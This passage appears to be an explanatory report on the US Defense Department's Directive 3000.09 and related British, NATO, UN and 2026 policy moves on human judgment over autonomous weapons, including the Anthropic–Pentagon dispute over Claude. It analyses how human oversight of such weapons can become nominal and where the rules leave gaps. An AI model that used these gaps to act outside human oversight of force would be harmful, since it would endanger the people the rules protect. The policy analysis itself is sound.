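American military rules already call for some of these remedies, such as clear displays and training on a system's limits, but they do not require a human to approve every strike. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The revised version covers weapons that do some or all of the work of finding and attacking a target by themselves. It excludes unarmed drones and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

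### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under the central rule, designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule mentions commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment may be an officer who approved the mission hours before the weapon found a target.

The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticized the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. American officials have defended the flexibility by arguing that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable up to a point, since a crew with 12 seconds to check an incoming missile can't do what a reviewer with a whole night can.

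At a UN meeting in Geneva in April 2016, the US delegation explained why it preferred the term human "judgment" to human "control", which other countries were discussing. It described an operator who could control every aspect of a weapon but only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommended. The delegation said this operator would exercise little, if any, judgment.

This argument against the word "control" also sets a standard for the Pentagon's own systems. By the US government's account, having a human press "approve" isn't enough to satisfy the directive. But the directive provides no test for telling a reflexive approval from a considered one. A low rate of denials doesn't show that approvals are reflexive, because careful operators would also deny few recommendations if the software were excellent.

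### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. *Selecting* means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, to attack.

| Class | What the operator does | Example | Must senior officials approve the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group | A drone that steers itself to a vehicle its operator has marked | No |
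| Operator-supervised autonomous | Switches the weapon on and can stop an attack | Patriot in automatic mode | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous, without supervision | Switches the weapon on | The Swedish test drone, if its link failed and no pilot could step in | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A category such as all tanks of a particular model would not count as a "specific group". An officer who approves attacks on any launcher inside a marked area has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a weapon that carries out those attacks counts as autonomous.

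In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, provided that the operator still decides which to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons also include missiles that lock on after launch, for which crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will detect only the intended target when it switches on. These measures can fail, as they did when a Patriot interceptor destroyed the F/A-18 in 2003.

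A weapon's class also depends on how the military intends to use it. According to Just Security, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but a software setting and an order may be all that prevents them from doing so without it.

The directive may not cover target-selection software that is separate from the weapon, such as Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon could therefore apply it to a missile but not to the program that recommended the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition.

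### Permission to build, not permission to fire

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that crews have adequate training. These officials approve a type of weapon rather than its individual attacks, and once approved, the weapon may select and strike targets without further human approval.

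Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon. Officials have sometimes described it as stricter. In June 2026 a defence official described it as always keeping a human in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such requirement, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack "without further intervention by an operator".

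The exceptions to senior review cover mostly defensive uses. Officials need not review an operator-supervised weapon that protects a base or crewed vehicle from a sudden or massed attack, provided it selects equipment, not people, as targets. Operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles are also exempt. These exceptions make sense because the crews involved have the least time to respond, but they also cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and operators supervising Patriots have fired on friendly aircraft.

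In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon the directive covers.

### When a weapon can't follow its operator's intent

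A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. The Pentagon's 2012 version of this rule mentioned only time, and the 2023 version added the area and other limits.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack launchers inside a marked area until noon. At noon, the drone has found a launcher but not reached it. It must break off the attack or request permission to continue, and if jamming has cut the link, it can only break off. The same should apply if wind carries the drone outside the area.

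The rule works well for limits that a machine can measure, such as the time and its own position, but it helps much less when the machine misidentifies a target. If the drone mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, its software will show it attacking a launcher inside the area and before noon, as the officer intended. The rule would not have stopped Patriot from firing at the Tornado either.

The 2012 directive had a stricter rule for drones that lose their link. Designers had to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft would not select and attack targets after losing the link unless an authorized person had already selected them. The 2023 text has no such clause. Removing it had a limited effect, because a weapon that picks its own target after losing the link no longer fits the definition of semi-autonomous and would normally need senior approval. But engineers now have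 to work out from the definitions what used to be an explicit instruction.

Another change in 2023 made the rules on displays more specific. A display must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, if Hawley's account of the "ready" order is right.

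### Britain's wording

Britain accepts the word "control" but leaves similar room for interpretation. According to a comparison of several allies' policies on The Cove, a professional education site for the Australian Army, a British rulebook of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight". The defence ministry's wider policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care and clear human responsibility.

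An officer who draws the boundary, chooses the types of target and sets the deadline is involved in the attack. Whether that involvement is enough depends on the context, and the quoted phrases do not specify which contexts require someone to look at each target. British and American officers could disagree about the word "control" and still approve the same mission in the same way.

### The rewriting of the directive in 2026

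On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It requires the new version to respect the chain of command and adapt to changing technology. The order doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, but it calls for AI that is "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor what a system does and correct it.

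Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that month about the risk a hurried update posed to American and allied troops. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. The government had not published the update by late September, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

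Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the draft defence bill it finished on June 10, and tried to make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let people supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control if something failed. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

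Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the existing rules. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the military had triggered the full senior review, as Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The military may have wanted no weapon that needed this review, or it may have classified its weapons to avoid it. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

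### Meaningful human control at the United Nations

Campaigners brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate in 2013 to demand that human involvement in the use of force be informed and effective, not nominal. Countries have discussed the phrase in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons but have never agreed on a definition. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

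Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement on meaningful human control in 2018. The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated the concept in a joint statement in September 2025. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want a treaty partly because a national policy is easy to change. For example, a president could order the American directive to be revised in 90 days.

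The negotiators' 2025 draft of proposed rules for war included measures to reduce operators' automation bias, a problem researchers had studied in the laboratory. A government could try to meet such a requirement just by warning operators not to trust the software too much. In experiments, however, a general reminder to check carefully did not improve people's use of advice.

The text became weaker in September 2026. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. On the last day of the session, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards in a closed meeting, after observers from campaign groups had left. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deleted passages had required weapons to work predictably and reliably, people to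 consider ethics when using them, and a human to review targets identified by AI before a strike.

The Post relied on three people who knew about the talks and on documents it had seen. Xinhua has its own reasons to publicize American obstruction. If the account is right, the United States opposed some requirements in its own directive, since the Pentagon's principles also call for reliable AI. It may have wanted to keep them as policy it could waive or rewrite. The requirement to review targets before a strike would have gone further than the directive, which lets an approved autonomous weapon attack without that review.

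The talks had no legal force, but Tan notes that an agreement could lead to a binding treaty. Governments planned to meet again in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss whether to pursue a treaty. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The case against a treaty is serious. The American memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and if that is true, a treaty might restrain only the governments that obey it. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because a software setting can determine whether a drone waits for approval or attacks without it, and an army could change that setting after the inspectors left.

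Campaigners could reply that a treaty would still restrain the governments that take their obligations seriously, and could require them to keep records for investigators. But it would help the person approving a strike only if it contained more than the phrase "meaningful human control", because a government could accept that phrase as law and still give its reviewers 20 seconds per target.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

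In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the June memorandum bars suppliers from being able to switch off AI that the military depends on.

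The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. The company argued that the government was retaliating against it for its speech.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a hurried reviewer who approves Claude's suggestions in Maven, because a human still makes the decision.

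### What the rules leave out

An approver needs enough time, some information that the software did not produce, and a manageable number of decisions. A force also needs records of mistakes to find out whether its approvers catch them. Neither the American directive nor the Senate draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it, sets a number for any of these.

| What the check depends on | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (2026) |
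|---|---|---|
| Time | The weapon must keep to the intended timeframe, but there is no minimum for the human | A way to intervene or stop the weapon |
| Independent information | Clear displays, status feedback and data sources that staff can audit | "Adequate" monitoring data for the operator |
| Workload | No limit on vehicles or decisions per person | No limit listed |
| Error records | Data on the system's performance after it enters service | Records of how the system selected targets, and a store of data on failures and near misses |

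The directive has a senior official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for the risk and reliability of a weapon's autonomy. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in the system and in exercising judgment, but it sets no minimum share of planted errors that a trained operator must catch.

It also does not require an independent source of information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to headquarters, and a clearer display would not have made up for that.

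Some of the missing requirements may be in the rules of engagement, doctrine and weapon procedures that the directive refers to, many of which are secret. Planned American strikes normally go through a review a day or two before the attack, though the directive specifies no such period. If a unit has limits that the public rules omit, outsiders can't check whether it has broken them.

The best argument against a universal minimum review time is that no single figure would suit every decision. Two minutes per target would be too long for a missile crew and too short for someone reviewing a building. The directive's rules on which weapons need senior review already separate urgent defence from other uses. The Pentagon could use the same distinction to require a longer check for planned strikes, and let commanders shorten it if they recorded why. A limit on workload could also vary with the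 task. Aviation regulators already limit how long airline pilots may fly, even though some flights are harder than others.

Records would show how many errors supervisors stop, which is the largest gap in what is known about them. The collection of near misses proposed in the Senate draft could begin to provide that count if units had to report every wrong proposal their operators denied. The draft would also give the Pentagon's operational test office more weapons to assess, in a year when the Pentagon asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
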